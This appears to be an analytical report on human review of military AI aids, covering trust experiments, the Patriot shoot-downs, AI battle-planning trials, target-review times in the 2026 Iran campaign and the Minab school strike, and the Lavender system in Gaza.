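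People were more likely to switch when their first answer had been wrong. This kept their accuracy after disagreement above the 46 per cent or so it would have been if they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often. Those who kept their first answer had also been more confident at the start (66 on a scale of 100) than those who switched (49).

Whether this much trust was unreasonable depends on what people believed about the robot. If someone thinks the robot is as accurate as they are and makes its mistakes independently, they should consider each answer equally likely to be right when the two disagree. By that reasoning, switching half the time would be no worse than never switching, and the reversal rate of 58 per cent is only slightly higher than half. The robot had told people that it could process images but might be wrong. Their trust was misplaced, but they had no way to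 discover this because they never learned whether any answer was correct.

In a second experiment, Holbrook and colleagues varied how human the robot seemed. People trusted the most humanlike version modestly more than the least humanlike one, and they again reversed most of the decisions the robot disagreed with. In the first experiment, the researchers had found no difference between a robot in the room and one on a screen. Making a military aid look less human is therefore unlikely, on its own, to prevent over-reliance.

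The results from West Point and the drone simulation are hard to compare because the cadets could check the easier images against a guide, while people in the drone task had only a fading memory of a symbol. The drone task also had no time limit for answering, so it shows the effect of missing evidence rather than of a deadline. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to copy how armed forces identify targets, but it resembles the position of an officer who receives a conclusion drawn from intelligence they can't see.

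*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian study by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, tested whether software that labelled objects on a screen changed people's decisions to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes. The labels made no significant difference in fairly simple scenes, where people were confident in what they saw. This is some reassurance that people won't over-rely on the labels, but it also gives little reason to expect the labels to prevent mistakes. They might matter more in smoke or darkness, when people need help and have more difficulty checking it.

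### What serving personnel trust

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) has the largest military sample, with 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica of a real AI system for recommending targets in two experiments. Shereshevsky (2026), who did this work with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky reports finding no evidence of automation bias and warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

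These experiments are strong evidence that military personnel do not automatically prefer a machine's advice to a person's. But lower approval of the machine's recommendations counts as algorithm aversion only if the strikes should have gone ahead, since refusing a strike that would kill many civilians could be the right decision. Personnel can also trust both sources too much. If they approved 80 per cent of bad strikes recommended by people and 70 per cent of those recommended by AI, a comparison of the two sources would show a preference for people but hide the larger problem, which is that personnel approved most of the bad strikes from both.

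More detail could also have good or bad effects. *Black Box Warfare* credits explainable AI with more thoughtful evaluation of its recommendations, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*. In some experiments on civilians, however, explanations made people accept wrong answers more often. To tell these effects apart, researchers would need to count how often personnel approve good strikes and bad ones, with and without the added detail.

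Surveys also suggest that senior American officers' trust in military AI is conditional. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to rate their trust in imaginary military AI systems. Each officer saw nine descriptions that varied in features such as accuracy, human control and civilian deaths. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Trust was 0.68 when humans shared control with the system and 0.59 when it was fully autonomous. It fell to 0.47 for systems that caused the most civilian deaths.

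The officers also trusted systems more when international rules governed them. One wanted more than 95 per cent accuracy before trusting a strike system that had no human to hold accountable. Lushenko argues that such answers contradict the claim that service members defer uncritically to machines. The answers show that these officers believe they should not defer uncritically, but are weaker evidence of what the officers would do with a recommendation on the screen and a minute to respond. Lushenko notes that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety or lack of sleep of a real crisis.

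Younger people in training may demand less accuracy from AI than senior officers do. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Lushenko describes the officer sample as a convenience sample of nearly 100, which does not represent the US military. He gave the same survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares university students to become officers. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. This difference is another reason not to treat the West Point results as a guide to commanders. The cadets' views may change with rank and experience, or the next generation of commanders may be more trusting.

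People also say they distrust a machine's moral judgment. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI and human advisers on ethical military decisions, participants who received advice from a robot often doubted that it understood right and wrong. None described following it blindly. Those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. These explanations may be sincere, but people cannot always tell what influenced them. Someone whose thinking started from the robot's answer might give the same reasons as someone who reached that answer alone.

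### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army used Patriot, a missile system designed to identify and engage threats faster than people can unaided. On 22 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the Tornado case, the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was coming straight at them. The system sent a query to identify friendly aircraft and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. The ministry found that they had followed their rules of engagement.

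The Patriot crew's mistake began with the system's settings. The defence minister, Ivor Caplin (2004), told Parliament that several causes contributed: the Tornado's identification equipment had failed, Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too wide, and the rules of engagement did not do enough to protect friendly aircraft. FlightGlobal (2004) adds that the inquiry suspected a power failure in the identification equipment, which seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working normally.

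The battery was also operating autonomously because of the state of its communications equipment. "Autonomously" here means that it was working apart from other units, not that the missile launched itself. With better links, those units might have told the crew that a friendly jet was approaching.

Training also contributed. The Patriot crew were fully qualified, but their training had focused on generic threats rather than those they would meet in Iraq, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. It had also taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The British inquiry thought that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been dangerous if the Tornado had really been a missile, so the crew's deadline depended on the system's wrong label.

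In both Gulf wars, Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored it, but it also fired on friendly aircraft an unacceptable number of times, particularly in 2003. In *The Human Side of Automation*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) attribute the friendly fire to misclassified radar tracks. They warn that operators who supervise an automatic process can lose situation awareness and skill, both of which they still need when the process goes wrong.

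The mode also determines what happens if the operator runs out of time to check a target. A system that needs approval will hold fire, while one that fires unless vetoed will launch. Relying on a veto can make sense against a ballistic missile that will arrive within seconds, but a slow or distracted operator may then fail to stop a launch against a friendly aircraft. In the Tornado case the crew decided to fire, so the lack of time to check mattered even without an automatic launch.

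Automation bias is too simple an explanation for the Tornado shoot-down. The crew acted on a machine's wrong classification, but the system had checked for a friendly reply and the crew had followed their rules. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation can cause the same kind of error by ordering people to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies, even if no operator is biased. Ignoring a system's correct data can be just as deadly, as it was on the Vincennes.

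A hypothetical example shows why the settings matter so much. Suppose that 1,000 friendly aircraft approach a battery for every real anti-radiation missile, and that the system labels every real missile correctly but also labels 1 per cent of the aircraft as missiles. It then produces ten false alarms for each real one. If 2 per cent of aircraft fail to answer an identification query, 0.2 false alarms per real missile remain after the query, so an alarm with no reply is right 83 per cent of the time. If 10 per cent fail to answer, it is right half the time, although the crew sees the same symbol in both cases.

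Narrower criteria that mislabelled only 0.1 per cent of aircraft as missiles would raise the share of correct missile labels from 50 to 91 per cent without taking any of the crew's time. They might also exclude some real missiles, so an army would have to weigh that risk against the risk to its own pilots' lives before deploying the battery.

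## Aids that generate battle plans

A Patriot crew has to accept or reject a single recommendation, often within a minute. A headquarters staff usually has longer, but it has to write plans as well as choose between them. Software can now draft those plans in seconds. How much that helps depends partly on whether the staff needs several plans to compare, a question armies debated long before AI could draft them.

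### The formal process

Most Western armies teach similar planning procedures. In the US Army's seven-step version, the staff receives the mission, analyses it, develops courses of action, analyses each one, compares them, obtains approval for one and writes the orders. The National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998) describes three courses of action as typical. The staff wargames each one, working through how the enemy might respond and what would happen next.

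Schmitt and Klein's *A Recognitional Planning Model* (1999) drew on observations of US Army, Navy and Marine Corps command posts. Most staffs ignored the formal planning procedure on operations, and even in exercises unless someone was checking. Staffs that did follow it often added two inadequate plans to bring the total to three. Bryant's review for the Canadian military, *Concepts for intuitive and abbreviated planning procedures* (2005), relays another criticism, that staffs compare options before developing any of them far enough to show which would make the best plan.

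The Swedish Army's old planning procedure had 21 steps and required staffs to consider at least two options for the enemy and three for their own side. Peter Thunholm, an army officer who later designed its replacement, said that with the methods he had learned in training, "you never finished in time" (*He wants to contribute to improving the work of the Armed Forces*, Swedish Defence University, 2021). Such procedures also serve as checklists and give officers who have never met a common way of working, as Thunholm acknowledged in *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande* (2000), but a staff can get both benefits without writing three plans.

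### Planning around one option

Schmitt and Klein's alternative applies the recognition-primed decision to a whole headquarters. The commander, who is usually the most experienced person there, sketches one course of action while still working out what the mission requires. The staff tests whether the sketch is feasible and divides it into tasks for particular units. It then wargames this one plan against several enemy options and drafts the orders as it goes. In one incident, four officers in a division's planning cell used this approach to produce a revised order in 35 minutes.

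A staff that develops only one plan may discover late that it will not work. Schmitt and Klein answer that rejecting one plan and developing another still takes less time than developing several and comparing them. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a plan takes an hour to develop and half of all plans turn out to be workable. A staff that develops one at a time needs two hours on average to find a workable plan, while a staff that always develops three needs three hours. Both staffs have the same one-in-eight chance of having no workable plan after three hours.

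The slower staff spends an extra hour and gets a choice of plans. The choice is useful only if comparing the options leads to a better plan, and Bryant found little research to support this assumption. That lack of support doesn't show the assumption is false, and a staff with plenty of time may still benefit from a choice.

*The 7-Step Model*, a monograph on US Army planning, defends the formal process on the grounds that commanders will not always have the experience they need to recognize a situation, because future enemies will use unfamiliar tactics and promotion puts officers into jobs they have not done before. This is a good reason not to rely on a commander's first idea, but a weaker reason to write three plans, since all three may be poor if the enemy is also unfamiliar to the staff.

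### Tests of the two methods

Thunholm turned Schmitt and Klein's model into a Swedish method called Planning Under Time-pressure and compared it with the old procedure in two experiments. *The Planning Under Time pressure model* (Thunholm, 2006) reports that officers decided significantly faster with the new method. Their plans were about as good in the first experiment and better in the second. Planning groups at division level worked about 20 per cent faster. The officers were also more confident in their decisions, but confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and Thunholm was testing his own design. About 90 per cent of the officers committed to a plan earlier than the method prescribed. Sweden adopted the method, although *Rethinking military planning* (Wallin) notes that the forces use it mainly at lower tactical levels.

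A Canadian test shows why an early choice may save less time than it seems to. In *Development and Evaluation of an Intuitive Operations Planning Process* (Bruyn Martin, Bandali and colleagues, 2006), two teams of five or six people planned a defensive operation one day and an offensive one the next. Each team used the formal process on one day and a one-option process on the other.

| Average time from the start | One-option process | Formal process |
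|---|---|---|
| To choose a course of action | 2 hours 25 minutes | 5 hours 59 minutes |
| To finish the orders | 5 hours 45 minutes | 6 hours 27 minutes |

The teams chose a plan more than three and a half hours earlier with the one-option process but finished only 42 minutes earlier, because most of the detailed work came after that choice. Even this saving is uncertain, since both teams were faster on the second day, whichever process they used, and one finished sooner with the formal process.

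A different expert observed each of the two teams. The first expert rated the plans from the two processes about equally. The second preferred the plans from the one-option process, but that team had used it on its second day, when it had more practice. The same team also kept a second plan in reserve because it was uneasy about relying on one. The test showed no sign that dropping the comparison harms plans, but with only two teams it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

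Schmitt and Klein thought software could check feasibility, help allocate forces and produce the written orders. They did not think it was suited to generating the plan itself, which they believed needed creativity and expertise.

### The US Air Force trials

In 2025 the US Air Force tested battle-planning software in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). For the second trial, DASH-2, six companies and one Air Force team spent two weeks building tools to match weapons and aircraft to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, making them about 400 times faster per plan.

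Some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who helped run the trials, said the errors were subtle. His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan in which the AI chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. An officer who knows the weapon might see the problem at once, but one who doesn't could easily approve the plan.

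The Air Force's own announcement was more positive. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley wrote that the software was about as accurate as people. This is consistent with Claude's account, because people's plans can fail too. Henley also reported that one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. At least two-thirds of the errors in that case must therefore have had a common cause. A developer could remove them with one correction, but until then, several of the plans an officer sees during an operation may fail for the same reason.

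Matching weapons to targets is closer to allocating forces than to inventing a plan, so DASH-2 is a weak test of Schmitt and Klein's view. The third trial, DASH-3, went further, giving American, Canadian and British personnel problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and that the Air Force judged 48 per cent of these viable. AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable.

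Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* describes conditions that favoured the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said that the organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training and put the participants under stress. Most participants knew air operations best, but the problems also involved other kinds of forces. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The organisers also used unclassified approximations of the classified networks and performance data that officers normally use, so that companies could take part without security clearance for their software.

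People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of missile and jammer performance. People often forgot or misremembered the details. The company that made the best tool had reworked the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The 97 per cent therefore partly reflects careful human preparation before the timing began. In a war, someone would have to repeat some of that work whenever the data changed, which would add to the time required.

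The comparison is also between the best of several tools and all the participants. The best group of officers may have done much better than 48 per cent, and the average tool may have done worse than 97 per cent. It is unclear from either account how many plans the percentages are based on or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Even so, the gap is so wide that the best tool probably produced better plans than most participants under these conditions.

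It is harder to tell whether the tools had overcome the kind of error Claude described. The simulation did not fully include weather, so the organisers announced effects such as airfield closures themselves. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant AI output), but a plan with no invented facts can still use the wrong sensor for the conditions.

Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that units can carry out. If it takes 20 per cent of the planning time, even instant generation would make the whole process only 1.25 times as fast. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The Air Force announced more trials for 2026.

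### Help where people are least able to check it

The DASH-3 result fits what research on expertise would predict, since most participants had not practised problems of this kind. An experienced planner would probably have done better on a familiar airstrike, leaving the software less room to improve on the plan. The trial is still relevant because armed forces face unfamiliar problems in war, but it does not show that AI plans better than experts in their own field.

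People are also least able to judge a machine's plan when the problem is unfamiliar. An officer who has never worked with jammers may not know that a plan uses one beyond its effective range. Recognising a flaw can be easier than writing a good plan, so the 48 per cent figure does not measure how well the participants could check a plan, but it is a reason not to assume that they would catch subtle errors.

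How much the checker's expertise matters depends on the tool. Suppose a skilled checker accepts 95 per cent of the viable plans and 10 per cent of the flawed ones, while an officer outside their field accepts 80 per cent of the viable plans and 50 per cent of the flawed ones. The table shows what share of the accepted plans would be viable.

| Plans that are viable before checking | After an unfamiliar checker | After a skilled checker |
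|---|---|---|
| 97% | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| 70% | 78.9% | 95.7% |

With the better tool, the unfamiliar officer raises the share of good plans among those approved by about one percentage point but rejects a fifth of the good plans, so a commander might reasonably wonder whether the check is worth the time. If bad data reduce the tool's share of good plans to 70 per cent, however, one in five of the plans this officer approves will fail. A skilled checker would approve fewer bad plans. The officer may not know which row of the table applies that day, so removing skilled planners because the tool performed well in a trial is risky.

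### The time needed to check ten plans

The eight seconds in DASH-2 covered only generating the plans. Assuming an officer needs two minutes to check each one, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the 16 minutes the staff took to write three. Generating and checking the ten plans would take longer than 16 minutes if each check took more than about 95 seconds.

The aid is still faster per plan, since checking takes two minutes and the staff spent 5.3 minutes on each plan. It loses its advantage only because the officer has to check so many. Some tools produced far more than ten. Henley reports that two companies each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At two minutes each, checking the solutions to one problem would take ten hours.

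Showing one plan at a time would save the most. If 70 per cent of the plans are viable and the officer can recognise a viable one, the average number they have to read before finding one is

1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43 plans, or just under three minutes

Showing one plan at a time resembles how experienced commanders work, taking the first option that passes a check. A designer could also show three plans at once. If each plan takes two minutes to read and independently has a 70 per cent chance of being viable, reading all three would take six minutes, and the probability that at least one is viable would be 1 − 0.3³, or about 97 per cent. Seven more plans would add 14 minutes of reading but raise that probability by less than three percentage points.

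Both calculations assume that the plans fail independently, but the DASH-2 errors give good reason to doubt that. If the tool has overlooked the cloud, the officer may reject one plan after another without finding a viable one. A sensible design would let officers say why they rejected a plan, and the tool would then remove every other plan with the same fault. The order of the plans also matters, because an officer who sees a mediocre plan first may accept it and never see a better one.

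Another remedy is to check feasibility automatically, a task that Schmitt and Klein themselves consider well suited to software. A program can test whether a weapon's sensor works in the forecast weather, whether an aircraft has enough fuel and whether two tasks need the same tanker. Suppose such checks remove two of the three flawed plans from a set of ten. At the old pace of two minutes each, the officer still needs 16 minutes to read the remaining eight, so filtering alone saves only four minutes. If the officer also no longer has to examine fuel and sensors and can check each plan in 45 seconds, the eight plans take six minutes.

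That shortcut is safe only if the officer knows what the program has tested. A label such as "feasible" might lead the officer to assume that someone has also considered the enemy's response. The program would also need a correct forecast and an accurate count of available aircraft, since it would repeat any error in those data in every plan.

Generating many plans may still be useful. Ohlund points out that a bomber can approach a target from several directions, each with its own risks and need for refuelling or jamming, and that keeping several plans ready leaves options open as events develop. Software also removes part of Schmitt and Klein's objection, because alternatives no longer take hours to write and need not be fillers. The staff still has to understand them, but a tool could hold back most of its plans and show one only when the preferred plan fails, so that the officer does not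 have to read them all at the start.

Staff officers may learn less from checking a plan, even carefully, than from writing one. Schmitt and Klein observed that people learn about a problem by planning for it, and that much of this understanding is lost when planners hand their work to others. Officers who had not taken part in the planning often did not use the documents they received, because they did not understand the reasoning behind them. A staff that receives its plan from software is in a similar position. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an American participant in DASH-3, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Completing such a plan takes longer than approving it, but may give officers some of the understanding they will need when they have to change it.

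## Human review when machines propose many targets

Officers reviewing a list of proposed targets must check every one because their forces may strike all those they approve, whereas a staff reading AI-generated battle plans can stop once it finds one that works. Software that lengthens the target list leaves less time for each check, so the army needs more reviewers or a faster way of checking to keep the reviews as thorough.

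The deadline for reviewing a proposed target often comes from the reviewer's own side, not the enemy. A ship's crew has about a minute to respond to an incoming missile, whatever software they have. But a barracks will usually still be there tomorrow, so an officer who has doubts about it can ask for a newer photograph. If a commander wants 1,000 targets struck today because the software can supply 1,000, the officer has to rush a decision that could have waited.

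### Minutes per case

The average time available for each review is

minutes per case = reviewers × minutes each works ÷ cases

Ten reviewers working 12 hours each have 7,200 minutes in total. The table uses that total to show what happens as the number of cases grows, assuming a proper check takes five minutes. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Cases per day | Minutes per case | Share that could get a five-minute check |
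|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 100% |
| 2,000 | 3.6 | 72% |
| 5,000 | 1.44 | 29% |

These figures overstate the time per case because they don't include breaks. With two hours off per shift, the reviewers have 1.2 minutes for each of 5,000 cases, and requiring two people to approve every target would halve that. To keep the original 7.2 minutes, the army would need 50 reviewers.

The number of wrong targets approved can grow faster than the number proposed. Suppose 5 per cent of proposals are wrong, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the mistakes when they have 7.2 minutes per proposal but only 40 per cent when they have 1.44. In the same total time, they would approve 10 wrong targets from 1,000 proposals and 150, or 15 times as many, from 5,000.

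An aid could avoid this by making checks faster too. If it put the newest photograph beside the old one and cut a proper check from five minutes to one, ten reviewers could handle all 5,000 cases.

### Rare errors and tired reviewers

A reviewer with seven minutes can look beyond the file, for example by finding out when a photograph was taken, searching for the address or calling the analyst who wrote the entry. If the time is cut to a minute and a half, the reviewer can do little more than read the file and decide whether it makes sense. A file based on an old photograph can still make sense, so hurried reviewers may miss the mistake because only looking beyond the file would expose it.

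Reviewers are also more likely to miss mistakes when mistakes are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images made to look like baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. They got used to answering "no" and gave up searching too soon.

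Some of those misses may have come from people pressing the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that the effect largely disappeared when people could take back their last answer. Wolfe's group then used more realistic baggage images, and people still missed many rare items when they could correct themselves. The group later found the effect in newly trained airport screeners too, so it is not limited to volunteers with nothing at stake.

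Long shifts make the problem worse. In Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people watched a pointer step round a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more of these jumps after the first half-hour. Target review is less monotonous because every case requires an answer, but a 12-hour shift is six times as long as Mackworth's test.

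A person who reviews mostly sound target proposals all day has a job like a baggage screener's, because both must catch a rare problem. The reviewer's task may be harder, since a knife is visible in the X-ray, while the evidence against a target may be in another database. Airports deal with rarity partly by inserting fictional weapons into the stream of X-ray images. A headquarters could similarly plant known mistakes in the review queue to keep reviewers alert and measure how many they catch, provided it had a reliable way to remove the planted cases before anyone could strike them.

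### What became faster in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by an Air Force officer, puts the American total at more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. In May, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a House subcommittee that its systems had helped forces strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". The main system was Maven, which now works with Anthropic's large language model, Claude.

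Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, says that one step now takes seconds but does not name it. Stanley also says that synchronising targeting across the region now takes hours instead of weeks. Much of the time seems to have been saved in gathering data and moving them between systems. Stanley describes analysts who used to switch between eight disconnected screens, and *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven lets staff plan a strike in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

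One of the most precise claims concerns warnings to pilots, not the choice of targets. The Washington Institute reports that warnings of Iranian threats used to take 20 or 30 minutes to reach American cockpits and now take two or three seconds. The benefit is clear because a pilot can use the warning at once and nobody has to approve a strike.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, writes that the Pentagon is reportedly using AI to recommend, locate and rank targets, and even to assess whether striking them is legal. If so, the reviewing officer receives a machine's answer to the legal check as well as its target recommendation, and may take the two as independent when they rest on the same data.

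AI's contribution to the campaign's pace is uncertain. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on Maven, points out in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that an air force could hit 1,000 targets in a day without AI. Many of the first day's targets probably came from lists that American analysts had built over years.

None of these accounts gives the time a person spent reviewing each target. In the Council on Foreign Relations panel discussion *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment derived the figure of 70 seconds from the number of strikes in a day. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is actually one every 86 seconds, and the average over 38 days is about one every four minutes. More importantly, these are intervals between strikes, not review times. If 50 people were reviewing targets at once, each could spend 72 minutes per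 target at a rate of one strike every 86 seconds. Reviewers could also have reviewed many targets before the war began.

Review time probably differs between deliberate and dynamic targets. Deliberate targets, such as bases, are selected and vetted in advance. Dynamic targets, such as a person leaving a bunker, appear during operations. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the panel that nominating and approving a dynamic target can take less than ten minutes. He also said that in every American war, commanders start asking for more targets after about two weeks of working through the deliberate list. He worries that this pressure could lead people to rubber-stamp what the software finds.

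According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had reportedly told Washington by July that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. If demand for strikes stayed high, reviewers would have had to rely more on newly found, less-vetted targets, but whether that happened is unknown. Shanahan wants the military to compare the accuracy of people, machines and the two together after the campaign. That comparison would be much more useful with a record of how long each review took and how often reviewers rejected a target.

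### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor counts 156 civilians killed, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media have reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes three strikes. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room, and the second hit that room.

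A preliminary US military inquiry found the United States responsible for the attack on the school, The New York Times (2026) reported in March. Human Rights Watch's *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) summarises the reported findings that American forces were attacking a Revolutionary Guard naval base that had once included the school building, and that Central Command officers had drawn up the coordinates from outdated data. The data reportedly came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to AP's *Top US intelligence officials set to testify about Iran war*.

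Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said the base was probably a deliberate target from a list that Central Command had kept for decades. Normally, people would have rechecked it in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Newer satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and even a list of Iranian businesses included the school. But a reviewer who saw only the old images had little reason to doubt the target entry, and would have gained nothing by studying them for longer.

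Later reports suggest that someone had noticed the problem. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, says that an analyst recorded changes at the site years before the strike, but that the note went unseen and the relevant systems did not share data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* repeats a more damaging account from CNN's sources. They said that the target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency".

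If CNN's sources are right, the software gave a correct warning and people overrode it to save time. That would be a failure of human review under pressure, though not automation bias in the usual sense. The time pressure came from the plan for the opening attack. The school building had been there for years, so the target itself did not require a quick decision.

Nobody has publicly established that AI contributed to the mistake. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and human error a likely one. In May, Lyngaas wrote in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that AI's role, if any, was still unclear. By November, according to O'Connor, media reports citing American officials listed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI among the causes. The Pentagon had still not released its findings.

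That phrase could describe several different failures. AI might have proposed the base as a target, but this fits poorly with reports that the base was already on an old list. It might have ranked or summarised an entry that people had already made, without showing how old the data were. Or staff might have skipped checks because the software let them prepare so many strikes at once. Only the targeting records could show which of these happened, and the inquiry has moved slowly. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN, 2026) reported in July that the case had sat for months with a military command while leaders held off ordering the usual intelligence review. Lawmakers demanded the findings that same week, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

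Shanahan's instinct was that people had missed the change and that AI was not the root cause, though he stressed that this was not based on inside knowledge. He thought software might one day catch such mistakes by comparing a target with public maps. Palantir, which builds Maven, already offers a check for nearby civilians, but users choose how wide an area it covers, which data it searches and how many times it runs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* The official list of places not to strike can also be out of date. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries do not get AI features that protect civilians because they rarely ask for them.

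### What Congress has heard

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists written testimony from five witnesses: Feldstein, the philosopher Joe Chapa, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. The witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-assisted decisions under control, according to Oliverio (2026), *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

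No Pentagon official was on the witness list, but the department had stated its position earlier in the year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "we follow the law and humans make decisions". A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for using AI lawfully rests with the human operator and the chain of command. The department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define which levels are appropriate.

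The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Hegseth's statement could be true whether an officer spends seven minutes or seven seconds on a target, but the critics' main complaint is about what the officer has time to do. Feldstein told O'Connor that the time for reviewing a target is "exceedingly small", but he gave no measurement, and the Pentagon has not published one that would settle the matter.

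Congress may not know either. Early in the war, NOTUS asked Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, whether a person approved every strike. He said he didn't have that level of detail and was not looking for it. Rob Wittman, another Republican on the committee, was confident that a human always decides whether to use a weapon (*House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*).

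### Twenty seconds per name

The commission also recorded the best-known claim about review time, which comes from Yuval Abraham's 2024 report in +972 Magazine on the Israeli army's war in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that a system called Lavender used AI to mark people as suspected militants, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike and described his role as a stamp of approval.

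According to the report, the officers mainly checked that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. This check could catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a male civilian. Spending ten minutes on it instead of 20 seconds would hardly have helped, so what the officers checked matters at least as much as how long they took.

Abraham also reported that the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found the system about 90 per cent accurate, and then let officers rely on the list. If the same rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong. The 10 per cent error rate applied to the people Lavender had marked, not all of whom the army attacked, though Feldstein later described it as an error rate for strikes.

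The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. In its denial, the army gave no alternative to the figure of 20 seconds of review per target, and its directives do not show how officers behaved in the first weeks of the war. But the 20 seconds is one anonymous officer's estimate of his own practice, and it may not hold for other units or later months.

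Much of the later commentary adds little independent evidence. Just Security wrote in 2026 that operators often treated Lavender's recommendations as if they were human decisions, which closely follows Abraham's wording. The Guardian's 2024 account drew on the same six officers. The Washington Post's *Israel built an 'AI factory' for war* (2024) went further. Its sources said that the army had once required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction and cut this to one when the war began. One soldier told the newspaper that some troops had attacked people without any confirmation from human intelligence. These accounts support the claim that review weakened, but they do not confirm the 20-second figure.

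Ten officers working 12-hour days could review 37,000 names in less than two days at 20 seconds each. At ten minutes each, they would need 51 days, but 100 officers could finish in just over five. Checking the whole list properly would have taken a lot of staff time, but an army of Israel's size could have done it, at least for names that did not require an immediate decision.
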